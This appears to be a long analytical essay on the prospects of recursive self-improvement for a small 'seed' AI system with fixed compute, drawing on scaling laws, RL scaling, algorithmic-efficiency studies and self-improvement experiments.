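Apples remaining = λ × e^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ − *r*ₐ*x*ₐ) + (1 − λ) × e^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ)

Here *x*ₕ is the amount spent on people and *x*ₐ the amount spent on agents, and *r*ₕ and *r*ₐ are the rates at which people and agents find apples. The first term of the sum is the apples on the lower branches, which both can pick, and the second is those that only people can pick.

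Suppose the agent can reach 40 of 100 apples. Each $1,000 spent on the agent halves the number left within its reach, while each $1,000 spent on people removes a tenth of all the apples left.

| Spent on one or the other | Apples left by the agent | Apples left by people |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 80 | 90 |
| $2,000 | 70 | 81 |
| $4,000 | 62.5 | 66 |
| $5,000 | 61 | 59 |
| $10,000 | 60 | 35 |

The agent is ahead until the budget reaches about $4,600, its expenditure horizon in this example. A second copy of the agent doesn't help much, because it can reach only the same apples. This is why two agents aren't worth two people, even when one agent is worth one person for a week.

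An agent that starts from a well-optimised program will also get further than one that starts from scratch, because people have already made some of the harder improvements. But it will add less itself. So when a self-improving program reaches a high score, we need to know how much of the work people had already done.

To model recursive self-improvement, Cunningham and Shetty let the robot grow taller by eating the apples:

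Next generation's reach = β × (apples picked so far − minimum)

The robot has no reach until somebody has picked the minimum number of apples. After that, each extra apple adds β to the next generation's reach. Without further human work, each gain in reach exceeds the last only if β times the density of apples just above the robot's current reach is greater than 1.

Suppose each extra 1% of the apples adds 2 points of reach, and each new point of reach brings another 0.4% of the apples within range. Each gain is then 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 times the one before. If the agent first gains 10 points, it next gains 8, then 6.4, and its total gain never exceeds 50. If each point brought in 0.6% of the apples instead, the ratio would be 1.2 and the gains would grow.

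This is the same ratio as in the chain reaction, but here it depends on where the easy improvements are. As in the earlier example with a gap, a weak system could stall at a level with few easy improvements, while a stronger one that started above that level kept going.

The model leaves out that one discovery can make others easier, so people's work may create new improvements that are easy to find. It also sets too sharp a limit on what an agent can reach. In METR's experiment, the newer AI models' gains became more expensive but didn't stop at a clear limit.

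### Catching up is easier than discovering

A system can improve quickly by using methods that people have published. This makes it more capable, but doesn't show that it can find new methods once those run out.

By April 2026, the NanoGPT contest had made training 31 times faster. METR (2026) sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Ideas taken directly from papers and software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest only 1.6. Someone who could find, copy and adapt good ideas would have made training about 20 times faster without inventing anything.

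Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention. It was Muon, a new method for updating a model's weights, which developers later used in much larger models. About a third of the later records came from inventions. The July study estimates that a 1% speed-up cost about $200 of human work early on and $2,500 later, and that an invented change took about eight times as much effort for each 1% as a copied one. If the same ratio applied to a seed system that gained 1% a day by copying, it might gain 1% every eight days once it had to invent. A forecast based on its early speed would be much too optimistic.

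AI agents had helped set four of the records, each with a human partner. METR judged all four fairly shallow uses of existing ideas, although one agent noticed that one of the program's settings had had no effect for months. Recent human records chosen at random looked similar, so four examples aren't enough to conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people.

It can be hard to tell whether an agent discovered an improvement or remembered it from its training data. When METR started agents from a much older record, it found signs that their training data had included later solutions. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* avoids this problem by testing only whether agents can reproduce known improvements. In each of its 19 tasks, an agent gets the code for one record and has to reproduce the next, sometimes with the help of a description of the improvement.

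Some agents do beat the best human work, and they don't always need a new idea to do it. TTT-Discover, a method that keeps training its model on a problem during the search, improved on the best human versions of one graphics-chip kernel by more than 15%. The experts who had set the task said its strategy was similar to that of the best human solutions, "but executed better".

A modest seed system that can read what others have published could therefore improve a long way before it had to discover anything new. But copying can't take it past the best published work, and leading companies keep many of their methods secret.

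### Did the loops run out, or did people stop them?

Writing in Interconnects, Lambert expects gains to flatten because self-improvement is lossy. He argues that agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's loss, but building a leading model means improving many things at once without making others worse. Running more agents helps less and less, because copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas. Even if the agents improve, people still have to decide which projects get the compute.

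METR's results support the first two points. The agents spent much of their budget on small variations of a few settings, and some of their gains worked only for the exact target in the contest. Lambert's point about companies applies less to a small seed system, which might have sole control of its few chips but would be limited to them.

One reply is that the gains in these experiments flattened because people froze the model or gave it too little time. The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't improve the model it ran on, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its scaffold scored higher with a newer model. The newer models METR tested found real improvements where the older ones had found none.

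Tests by the AI company Prime Intellect show that progress also depends on how long a program runs. Its version of the NanoGPT task counts training steps, starting from 3,290, and the human record is 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 closed about 41% of that gap in a day and 82% in just under nine days. Claude Opus 4.8 closed 39% in three days. However, people had already shown that 2,600 steps were possible, so these results are mostly evidence about catching up with human work.

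The reply explains why a plateau in one experiment may not be a permanent limit. But R-Zero does update its weights, and its gains still shrank quickly. The hyperagents reached about the same level after 200 rounds whether or not they started with a better improver. Neither a longer run nor changeable weights is enough if the system gets poor feedback or can find few remaining good ideas.

Replacing the frozen model with a newer one from Anthropic also counts as outside help. A seed system would have to produce the better model itself, and none of these experiments has shown a small system doing that repeatedly.

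### How many loops are closed?

In all these systems, people kept control of something that affects how far the gains can go:

| System | What it can change | Did the improver get better? | What people kept fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its scaffold | Yes, at programming | The model, the tests and the choice of parents |
| Hyperagents | Its scaffold, including how it proposes changes | Yes, including on a new task | The model, the tests and the choice of parents |
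| AlphaEvolve | Algorithms, including some used to train Gemini | Only if the gains lead to a better Gemini | The goals, the tests and the training of new models |
| Autoresearch and METR's agents | The training script for a small model | No | The agent and the target |
| Absolute Zero and R-Zero | The model's weights | Partly, because the model learns to set better problems | The training algorithm and the rules for rewards |

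*Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) found that self-improving agents mostly rely on fixed loops designed by people, so these systems are fairly typical. Liu and colleagues warn that a steady series of better agents doesn't show that the improver has got better. The Darwin Gödel Machine's control run is an example of this.

In nearly all of the 1,250 papers surveyed by Chen and colleagues, a program produces the feedback automatically, but people check the results and decide what to use. Systems that make, test and adopt their own changes without human review are rare in every category, and rarest among systems that do AI research. Chen and colleagues pay particular attention to systems that could also rewrite their own standard of success, because there would then be no outside measure of whether they were still improving.

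Researchers have moved away from closed loops in self-correction. Early systems often had a language model criticise and correct its own answers, but without outside feedback this sometimes made the answers worse. Newer systems usually add an outside check, such as running the code or looking up a fact. Chen and colleagues call this a retreat from autonomy that made the systems more reliable. They also note that the most advanced work happens inside companies, and outsiders can see only what those companies choose to publish.

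## How much ability does extra compute buy?

None of the programs in the last section turned the model it ran on into a much better one. That usually takes training compute, and large laboratories have spent years measuring how much additional training compute improves a model. Their results matter even for a system that can't get more compute. Cunningham and colleagues treat a doubling of algorithmic efficiency as equivalent to a doubling of training compute, so the same results suggest how much a seed would gain from using its chips more efficiently.

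### The pretraining curve

As pretraining compute increases, a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve:

Loss = *E* + *a* × *C*^(−α)

*C* is the training compute, and *a* and α are constants that researchers fit to data. *E* is the irreducible loss, which even the best possible model would have because text is partly unpredictable. The rest is the reducible loss.

Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) puts this factor at roughly 90, which corresponds to an α of about 0.154. The estimate uses the results of Chinchilla, a 2022 study of how to divide compute between a model's size and its training data.

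Suppose a small system trains a model for a week and reaches a loss of 2.5, of which 1.7 is irreducible. With the same chips and methods, further progress would take this long:

| Compute | Training time | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 week | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 90 | 1.7 years | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| 8,100 | 155 years | 0.2 | 1.9 |

Doubling the compute removes only about 10% of the reducible loss. Even a seed with plenty of time to train could run out of memory or data. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) recounts the Chinchilla finding that model size and training data should grow at the same pace. Training compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so 90 times the compute means about 9.5 times as many weights and 9.5 times as much text.

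### Does the curve mean that self-improvement fades?

In 2022, the AI researcher Beren Millidge drew that conclusion in *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*. All known scaling laws were power laws with strongly diminishing returns, so each equal improvement needed more compute and data than the last. Millidge inferred that the chain reaction's *k* was below 1 and that scaling up existing models would not be enough to produce a rapid takeoff.

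Millidge also noticed that the exponents stayed almost constant over many orders of magnitude. If self-improvement behaved the same way, researchers could measure *k* in small, harmless models and predict it for large ones. He guessed, with 65% confidence, that models trained repeatedly on their own output would also show diminishing returns, and Song and colleagues' models later did.

The inference about *k* is weaker because the curve only shows the loss a model reaches with a given amount of compute, while *k* also depends on what a model with lower loss can do to get more compute or use it better. Millidge called this the main uncertainty, and acknowledged that scaling might push a model past a threshold where stronger kinds of self-improvement become possible.

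A small fall in loss can also make a large practical difference. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and one mistake ruins it. With an error rate of 1% per step, a model has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 0.5%, the length is about 138 steps. Fogelson and colleagues show that the error rate is roughly proportional to the reducible loss when both are small, so each halving of the reducible loss doubles the length of task the model can complete, even as the loss levels off.

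Changing the scale doesn't remove the diminishing returns, though. In this example, the model still needs 90 times the compute to handle tasks twice as long. To find out whether real models do better, we need a measure of ability that doesn't depend on loss.

### What compute has bought on tests of ability

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They gave each model an ability and each test a difficulty, and assumed that scores follow an S-curve:

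Expected score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

Here σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, and a model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its ability. The research group Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Ho and colleagues calculated the abilities without using compute data. When they plotted ability against the logarithm of training compute, the points lay close to a straight line, so each tenfold increase in compute went with about the same gain in ability. To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, they looked at three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Within each family, the models share a training recipe but differ in training compute.

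On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Within the LLaMA families, ten times the compute added 0.39 on average. At that rate, getting from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with no improvement in methods would take about 500 times the compute. But the rate differs between families, and using each family's rate separately gives estimates from 190 to 6,300 times.

The LLaMA average converts to about 10 points of the public index for each tenfold increase in compute. Cunningham and colleagues use a higher figure from Epoch's work, equivalent to about 15 points. Ho and colleagues warn that comparisons across all models tend to exaggerate the effect of compute, because newer models usually have better algorithms as well. This may explain part of the difference.

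These gains look much bigger when measured by METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when an AI has a 50% chance of completing it. When Epoch AI launched its index, five points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon, so steady growth on the index means exponential growth in the time horizon. Ten times the training compute would make the time horizon about four times as long if it adds 10 points to the index, and about eight times as long if it adds 15.

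A four- or eightfold gain in time horizon from ten times the compute is far more than the 1.4-fold gain we would expect if the time horizon had followed the reducible loss. So loss was a poor guide to ability, and Millidge's argument made compute look less useful than it was. The gain is still less than proportional to the increase in compute.

The index may also miss what matters most in a seed. Epoch AI says that a highly specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its own field. A system that was good at improving training code but poor at everything else could therefore score low.

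### Reinforcement learning on games

Reinforcement learning (RL) was slower to produce such regular curves. Rewards in games rarely rise smoothly with skill. In the shooting game StarPilot, for instance, an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10, but little more to score 15 or 20.

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, avoided this problem by measuring skill in units of compute. An agent's "intrinsic performance", *I*, is the least compute that would train any model of its type to the same score. They found that:

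*I*^(−β) = (*N*₀/*N*)^α₁ + (*E*₀/*E*)^α₂

*N* is the size of the model and *E* is the number of steps it takes in the environment. The other symbols are constants fitted to each game. Each term on the right is a separate bottleneck. If the model is too small, more practice eventually stops helping, and with too little practice a bigger model doesn't help much.

The law helps us decide how to divide compute between model size and practice. We can't use it to check whether returns diminish, because it defines performance as compute, so ten times the compute, used well, always gives ten times the performance. To check that, we need an ordinary measure of success. In CoinRun, where an agent either reaches a coin or fails, halving the ratio of failures to successes took roughly four to six times the compute, depending on the difficulty setting. That is much less than 90 times, but CoinRun is a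 simple game.

Until about 2023, larger RL models often did no better than smaller ones, and most developers spent extra compute on more practice. Two DeepMind systems from January 2023 began to change this. DreamerV3 learned faster and reached higher scores as it grew from 8 million to 200 million weights. Adaptive Agent's median score after 13 attempts at a new task rose from 0.77 to 0.95 as the main part of its network grew from 6 million to 265 million weights.

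Making Adaptive Agent larger helped only under some conditions. When it trained in just a flat, simple room, larger versions did worse. The 265-million-weight version learned almost nothing unless it first imitated a smaller agent that had already trained. A seed that only made itself bigger might therefore gain nothing without varied environments to practise in.

### Reinforcement learning on language models

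Developers use RL to train reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 to think at length before answering. They can therefore increase either the RL compute or the inference compute.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's charts to compare the gains from inference compute and reinforcement learning (RL) compute. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, 100 times the inference compute raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the RL compute. In a later chart covering o1 and o3, scores rose from about 26% to 88% with 10,000 times the RL compute, which fits this estimate.

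Matching the gain from using *x* times as much inference compute for thinking generally takes about *x*² times as much RL compute. In tests, o3 and GPT-5 each needed only about a third as much thinking as their predecessors to get the same score. This also fits the pattern if Ord is right that each model used about ten times as much RL compute as the one before.

At first, developers could still get large gains from RL with little increase in total training compute, because they had used so little RL. According to *Predictable GRPO* (2026), the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. Multiplying that stage by ten would have raised total training compute by about 33%. A second tenfold increase would have multiplied the total by about 3.5, and a third by about 8. Writing in November 2025, Ord expected the leading companies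 to get gains for little extra compute for perhaps one or two more tenfold increases.

A seed system that starts from a downloaded model could make the same gains with little compute. If it had to do its own pretraining, the base model would be poor and RL would have less ability to build on.

Ord's evidence is limited because it comes mostly from one company and a few tests, and because OpenAI removed the absolute amounts of compute from its original chart. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes the same criticism of the RL data, and adds that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. Models have kept improving since Ord wrote, but Cunningham and colleagues note that companies publish little about how RL scales, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from RL.

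### Do the gains reach a ceiling?

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits RL results with an S-curve:

Score = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*B*)

*C* is the RL compute, and *C*ₘ is the amount that brings half the possible gain. *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 80%, *C*ₘ is 1,000 chip-hours and *B* is 1:

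| RL compute (chip-hours) | Score | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.6% | |
| 100 | 25.5% | 4.9 points |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 24.5 points |
| 10,000 | 74.5% | 24.5 points |
| 100,000 | 79.4% | 4.9 points |

A faster method would lower *C*ₘ and get the model to 80% sooner. Getting past 80% would take a method or a model with a higher ceiling.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey that has since been updated, reports that the study used more than 400,000 chip-hours. The size of the model mattered most. A much larger model matched and then passed one with 8 billion weights, using a sixth of the RL compute. This puts a seed system at a disadvantage if its chips can fit only a small model. The researchers measured progress on new problems of the same kind as the training problems, so the results don't show whether the skill carries over to other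 kinds.

Later work suggests that many systems will never get near the ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that the plateau usually comes too late for most training runs with limited compute to reach it. Before the plateau, a straight line fits scores well when they are plotted against the logarithm of compute. In mathematics, the line also predicted scores reliably at up to twice the compute, while coding and planning results varied more. The fit agrees with the straight lines in Ord's charts but doesn't test Ord's comparison with inference compute.

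*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) points out that the slope is small near the start as well as near the ceiling. In the table, someone who stopped at 100 chip-hours would conclude that RL barely worked. A seed with little compute could easily make this mistake and abandon a method just before it started to produce larger gains.

Some plateaus also come from the training procedure. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) studied PPO, a common RL algorithm, on simulated robots and physics puzzles. It found that agents often stalled because each update changed their behaviour too much, given how noisy the data was. With more than a million copies of the environment running in parallel, an agent kept improving for a trillion steps, whereas one trained with the standard settings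 stalled within ten billion.

Stalled robots also started learning again when given smaller updates. A small seed system could use the same remedy without more chips, though smaller updates make learning slower.

### Thinking longer instead of training more

A model can make up for weaker training by spending more compute on each problem. It can reason for longer, or make many attempts and let a checker pick out a correct one. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, 20 attempts have an 88% chance of including at least one success. On real tests the gain is usually smaller, because some problems are so hard for the model that more attempts don't help.

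Two studies cited by Ord, one on board games, estimate that increasing inference compute about 1,000-fold can match the benefit of increasing training compute 100-fold. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many questions the system has to answer.

Suppose a seed has one chip, and its model took 1,000 hours to train and takes six minutes to answer a question. Training a new model with 100 times the compute would take 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years. The new model would be about ten times the size, so it would take an hour to answer each question. The seed could instead run its current model for 1,000 times as long on each question, which would take 100 hours, or about four days, per question. Training the new model would take less total time only if the seed had more than about 1,000 questions to answer.

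A small seed could concentrate its compute on a few important decisions, such as which change to its training method to try next, but unlike a large laboratory's models, it couldn't work at that level all the time. Fogelson and colleagues report that extra search eventually stops making board-game programs stronger, and that longer thinking brings sharply diminishing returns on METR's tasks.

### AlphaZero's loop

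A system that saves what it learns from a long search doesn't have to repeat the search. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, shogi and Go this way, from the rules alone:

1. A neural network looks at a position, suggests promising moves and estimates who will win.
2. A search follows those suggestions several moves ahead and uses the estimates to compare the results. The move it chooses is usually better than the network's own first choice.
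3. The program plays whole games against itself, searching before every move.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and who won each game.
5. The improved network guides the next round of searches.

After enough training, the network can immediately pick moves that it once needed a search to find, and a search that uses the improved network can find even better moves. This is recursive self-improvement, although people wrote the search and the training algorithm, and neither changed.

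AlphaZero shows that a system with almost no initial ability and no human examples can become stronger than any human player. But it started with a lot of compute. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, used more training compute than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

The loop also had diminishing returns. Hilton and colleagues cite studies of AlphaZero-style programs in Hex, Connect Four and Pentago, where each tenfold increase in training compute added about the same number of rating points, within a certain range. The loop improved so much because DeepMind kept supplying compute, not because each improvement reduced the compute needed for the next.

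Language models can use a similar loop in which they attempt each problem many times, then train on the successful attempts. Suppose a model solves 20% of its problems at the first attempt and 50% within 16 attempts. If training raises its first-attempt score to 40%, the model's weights now hold much of the benefit of the extra attempts. Another round will add little unless 16 attempts by the new model solve problems outside the original 50%, because its first-attempt score is already close to that limit.

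A program can keep improving more easily at board games than at AI research. In a board game, the rules always determine who won, the opponent improves at the same rate as the player, and simulating a game takes almost no compute. AI research has no such opponent, and testing an idea can take a long training run.

### With no more chips

On fixed hardware, total training compute grows in proportion to training time. If each tenfold increase brings 10 points on the index, a seed's progress slows almost to a stop unless its algorithms improve. With the same algorithms, a seed that has trained for one week would gain 10 points by week 10, another 10 by week 100, and another 10 by week 1,000, after about 19 years.

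A system with a fixed budget would also fall behind its competitors by some measures. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If it kept growing fourfold a year, and everyone shared the same improvements in algorithms and chips, the leaders' advantage over the fixed-budget system would grow by 6 to 9 index points a year.

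Fogelson and colleagues prove, however, that the gap eventually closes on any measure with a maximum, provided the smaller system's effective compute also keeps growing exponentially. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a supercomputer's advantage no longer matters for that purpose. A seed might likewise become good enough for some kinds of research long after the leaders did. But if it relied on algorithms and chips that other people had developed, it would be catching up with outside help.

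A seed system with a fixed set of chips would have to make its algorithms about ten times as efficient each year to gain 10 points a year by itself, and it would have to use those same chips for both experiments and training.

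## Can better algorithms make up for a shortage of compute?

If a seed system with a fixed set of chips makes its algorithms ten times as efficient, it can gain as much as it would from ten times the training compute. How long this takes depends on how fast algorithms improve at the scale its chips allow. For the largest training runs, the estimated rate is 2.5-fold a year, and a tenfold gain would take about two and a half years. For small runs, the estimate is 1.5-fold a year, and the same gain would take nearly six years.

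### Where the past gains came from

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models became 22,000 times more efficient at using training compute between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They started with a small model of 3.6 million weights that used the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They then replaced one modern part at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

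| Improvement | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| A better method of adjusting the weights (AdamW) | 1.67-fold |
| A better way to encode the order of words | 1.44-fold |
| A better activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input | 1.17-fold |
| A better schedule for the size of training steps | Less than 1.05-fold |

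Four changes separate a modern Transformer from one like the 2017 original. Multiplying their individual effects gives a 3.55-fold gain, but the actual combined gain was only 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than in a Model T. A seed system that tested its changes separately could overestimate their combined effect in the same way.

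The gains were much larger in experiments that varied the amount of compute. Before the Transformer, the leading design was the LSTM, a network that reads text one piece at a time and keeps a running memory. To reach a fairly high loss, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer. To reach a lower loss, which took both designs more compute, it needed 29 times as much. On the fitted curves, each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the Transformer's advantage. As they grew, the modern and 2017-style Transformers improved at almost the same rate, so the changes between them help a small model about as much as a large one.

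The other gain that depended on scale came from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended that developers with ten times the compute make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. The Chinchilla study found that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. According to the formula in Gundlach and colleagues' paper, switching to the Chinchilla rule makes training 1.2 times as efficient at 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and 3.4 times as efficient at 10²².

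They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for notable models in 2023. At that scale, the move from LSTMs to early Transformers brought a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla rule brought a 3.7-fold gain, and everything else they counted brought only a 2.6-fold gain. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold.

At very small scales, the total efficiency gain is less than 100-fold, even with generous allowances for better training data and better ways of splitting text into pieces. Cunningham and colleagues put the gain at 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, although the totals in the latest version of their paper imply a frontier rate nearer 2.1-fold. Over ten years, 1.5-fold a year compounds to about 58-fold, and 2.5-fold to about 9,500-fold.

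A new seed would probably start with a Transformer, so it can't repeat most of even the smaller gain. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the starting point matters with an imaginary series of ever larger models that all use the same improved Transformer design. The series gains about 63% in efficiency each year when compared with LSTMs, but it stays exactly twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer because the design never changes.

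### How far to trust the small-scale rate

Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight older graphics chips, with models of fewer than 30 million weights. Anson Ho of Epoch AI objects that they had to extend their curves by about five orders of magnitude to reach the scale of leading models. Small errors grow over that distance. If the difference in slope between Transformers and LSTMs were 25% larger or smaller, their estimated total could be anywhere from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold.

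The small-scale result is more reliable because it needs no such extension. But "small" here means roughly 10¹⁶ operations, which the gaming card in Byrnes's hardware estimate could do in about two minutes at full speed. In a week, the same card could do about 5 × 10¹⁹. A modest seed would therefore fall between the two ends of the range, and its rate of progress probably would too.

The study also leaves out some gains that might help small systems more than large ones, such as improvements in training data. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites evidence that filtering out poor text helps at low compute but can do harm at high compute. Filtering helps small models because they have little capacity to waste on bad text.

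Ho's best guess for all software progress, including better data and post-training, is about tenfold a year, with a likely range of 2- to 50-fold. That would be fast enough for our seed, but much of the progress may come from growth in compute or from data generated by larger models, and a small system working alone would have neither.

### When better algorithms stop helping

Economists usually assume that algorithms and compute multiply, so that ten times the efficiency is worth ten times the compute at any scale. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative:

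Capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

*A* is the quality of the algorithms, *T* is the training compute, and min(*A*, *T*) is whichever is smaller. Here is how it compares with the usual assumption:

| Algorithms (*A*) | Training compute (*T*) | Usual model (*A* × *T*) | Scale-dependent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

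With compute fixed at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. The further improvement helps only when the system gets more compute. In the last row, ten times as much compute raises capability a hundredfold.

The evidence doesn't support a ceiling as hard as this model implies, since small-scale progress has been slower than at the frontier but hasn't stopped. If the model were right, a seed with few chips would soon reach a ceiling of *T*², however good it was at research. It might even start there, because it could download algorithms that large companies had developed for much bigger machines.

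Cunningham and colleagues also offer a reply. Perhaps most known algorithms work best at large scale because companies with growing data centres looked for that kind. Few people had a reason to look for ways to get the most from a small training run. An AI with fixed compute would have that reason and might find methods the companies overlooked.

Work on small language models gives this reply some support. The training time needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year, and contestants in the NanoGPT contest made training 31 times faster in about two years. In both cases, people were concentrating on a small target. But the contest's later gains took much more work than its early ones, and contestants could borrow ideas from research that used far more compute.

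Forethought points out that scale dependence makes past progress a poor guide to future progress, which could be slower or faster. Progress without extra compute was slower than the usual estimates suggest, which is a reason to expect less of it in future. But if each level of compute has its own set of useful algorithms, the unexplored sets could be richer than the old ones. This possibility is more encouraging for a large company that stops buying chips than for a small seed, because many people have already explored the levels of compute available to one.

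### Can more thought replace experiments?

Finding a better algorithm takes both thought and trial runs. If a seed could make up for missing experiments by thinking harder, its shortage of chips would matter less. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for evidence in how companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to researchers' wages. They used this relationship:

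Compute per researcher = constant × (wage ÷ price of compute)^σ

The exponent σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily companies swap one input for the other. Suppose the price of compute halves while wages stay the same. If σ is 0, companies keep the same amount of compute per researcher, because neither input can replace the other. If σ is 1, they double it, and if σ is 2, they quadruple it. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

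The data cover OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. The paper reports 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although these dates allow for only 25. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways:

- **With compute as the input**, σ was 2.58, so researchers and compute were good substitutes.
- **With large experiments as the input**, σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers can't replace experiments at all.

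The second version assumes that a useful experiment must be nearly as large as the company's largest training runs, or at least a fixed fraction of their size. The number of experiments the company can run is then its research compute divided by the compute for a full training run.

The two versions disagree because, relative to wages, compute became much cheaper while full-size experiments became more expensive, as models grew so quickly. Companies spent a larger share of their money on compute as its price fell, which is what they would do if compute could replace researchers. But that share went into experiments even as each full-size one became more expensive, which suggests that researchers couldn't do without experiments.

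The answer depends on which version is right. If σ is above 1, AI researchers can keep progress accelerating on fixed compute, provided λ exceeds β in the earlier growth equation. If σ is below 1, adding researchers eventually stops helping, because compute limits the total research effort. Progress could then explode only if ideas got easier to find as the field advanced. Whitfill and Wu think this unlikely, because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI.

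In the middle case, σ is exactly 1. Ho and Whitfill guess that 1% more compute adds about 0.67% to research effort. With compute fixed, ten times as many researchers would then produce only 2.2 times the effort, and producing ten times the effort would take a thousand times as many researchers.

The data are too weak to choose between these cases. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. A mistake in that fraction wouldn't change σ if the true fraction stayed constant, but both estimates could be wrong if it changed over the years. The second estimate is especially doubtful, because a constant fraction means that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and the effect of that number is what the estimate is meant to measure. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

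The second version is less discouraging for a small seed than it looks, because a seed that trains small models only needs small experiments. If it spends half its time on experiments and half on a final training run, it can run one experiment as large as the final run for each model it trains. The same is true of a data centre that divides its compute this way. Having few chips doesn't reduce the number of experiments the seed can run at its own scale, but it may prevent the seed from finding out what works at a larger one.

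### How much compute goes on experiments

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth of that paid for the final training runs of models it released or announced. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data, unreleased models, and other research.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports similar shares at two much smaller Chinese companies that had just published their accounts. Final runs took about 23% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. Their share of the computation actually performed is probably somewhat higher, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a long training run does.

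If a seed with fixed hardware followed OpenAI's pattern, its final run would get only a tenth of its compute. Its experiments would have to make training ten times as efficient just to match what it could have achieved by using all its compute for one run with its old methods. It would keep those improvements for later rounds, though, so the experiments might still produce a net gain over time.

A seed could avoid much of this cost by copying. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the leaders to need fewer experiments, because they can learn from published work, rumours and the output of other companies' models. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't. The comparison is weak evidence, because it covers only three companies and the estimates for each are rough.

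### What small experiments can predict

The case for a compute bottleneck is weaker if small experiments predict the results of large ones. Whitfill and Wu give the example of a trial that uses a thousandth of the compute of a full run. If its result reliably holds at full scale, researchers can run a thousand such trials with the compute for one full run.

Small trials work for many improvements. Most of the changes Gundlach and colleagues tested helped by about the same factor at every size they tried, so one small run would have been enough to judge them. They detected even the Transformer's advantage, which grew with model size, on eight old chips by training models of several sizes and comparing the slopes. A small seed system could do the same.

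But small experiments also led to errors in the 2020 rule for dividing compute, partly because the models used were too small. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Other ideas fail at small scale and work at large scale. Training models to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time with a model as weak as GPT-2, so a seed limited to small models might wrongly reject the method.

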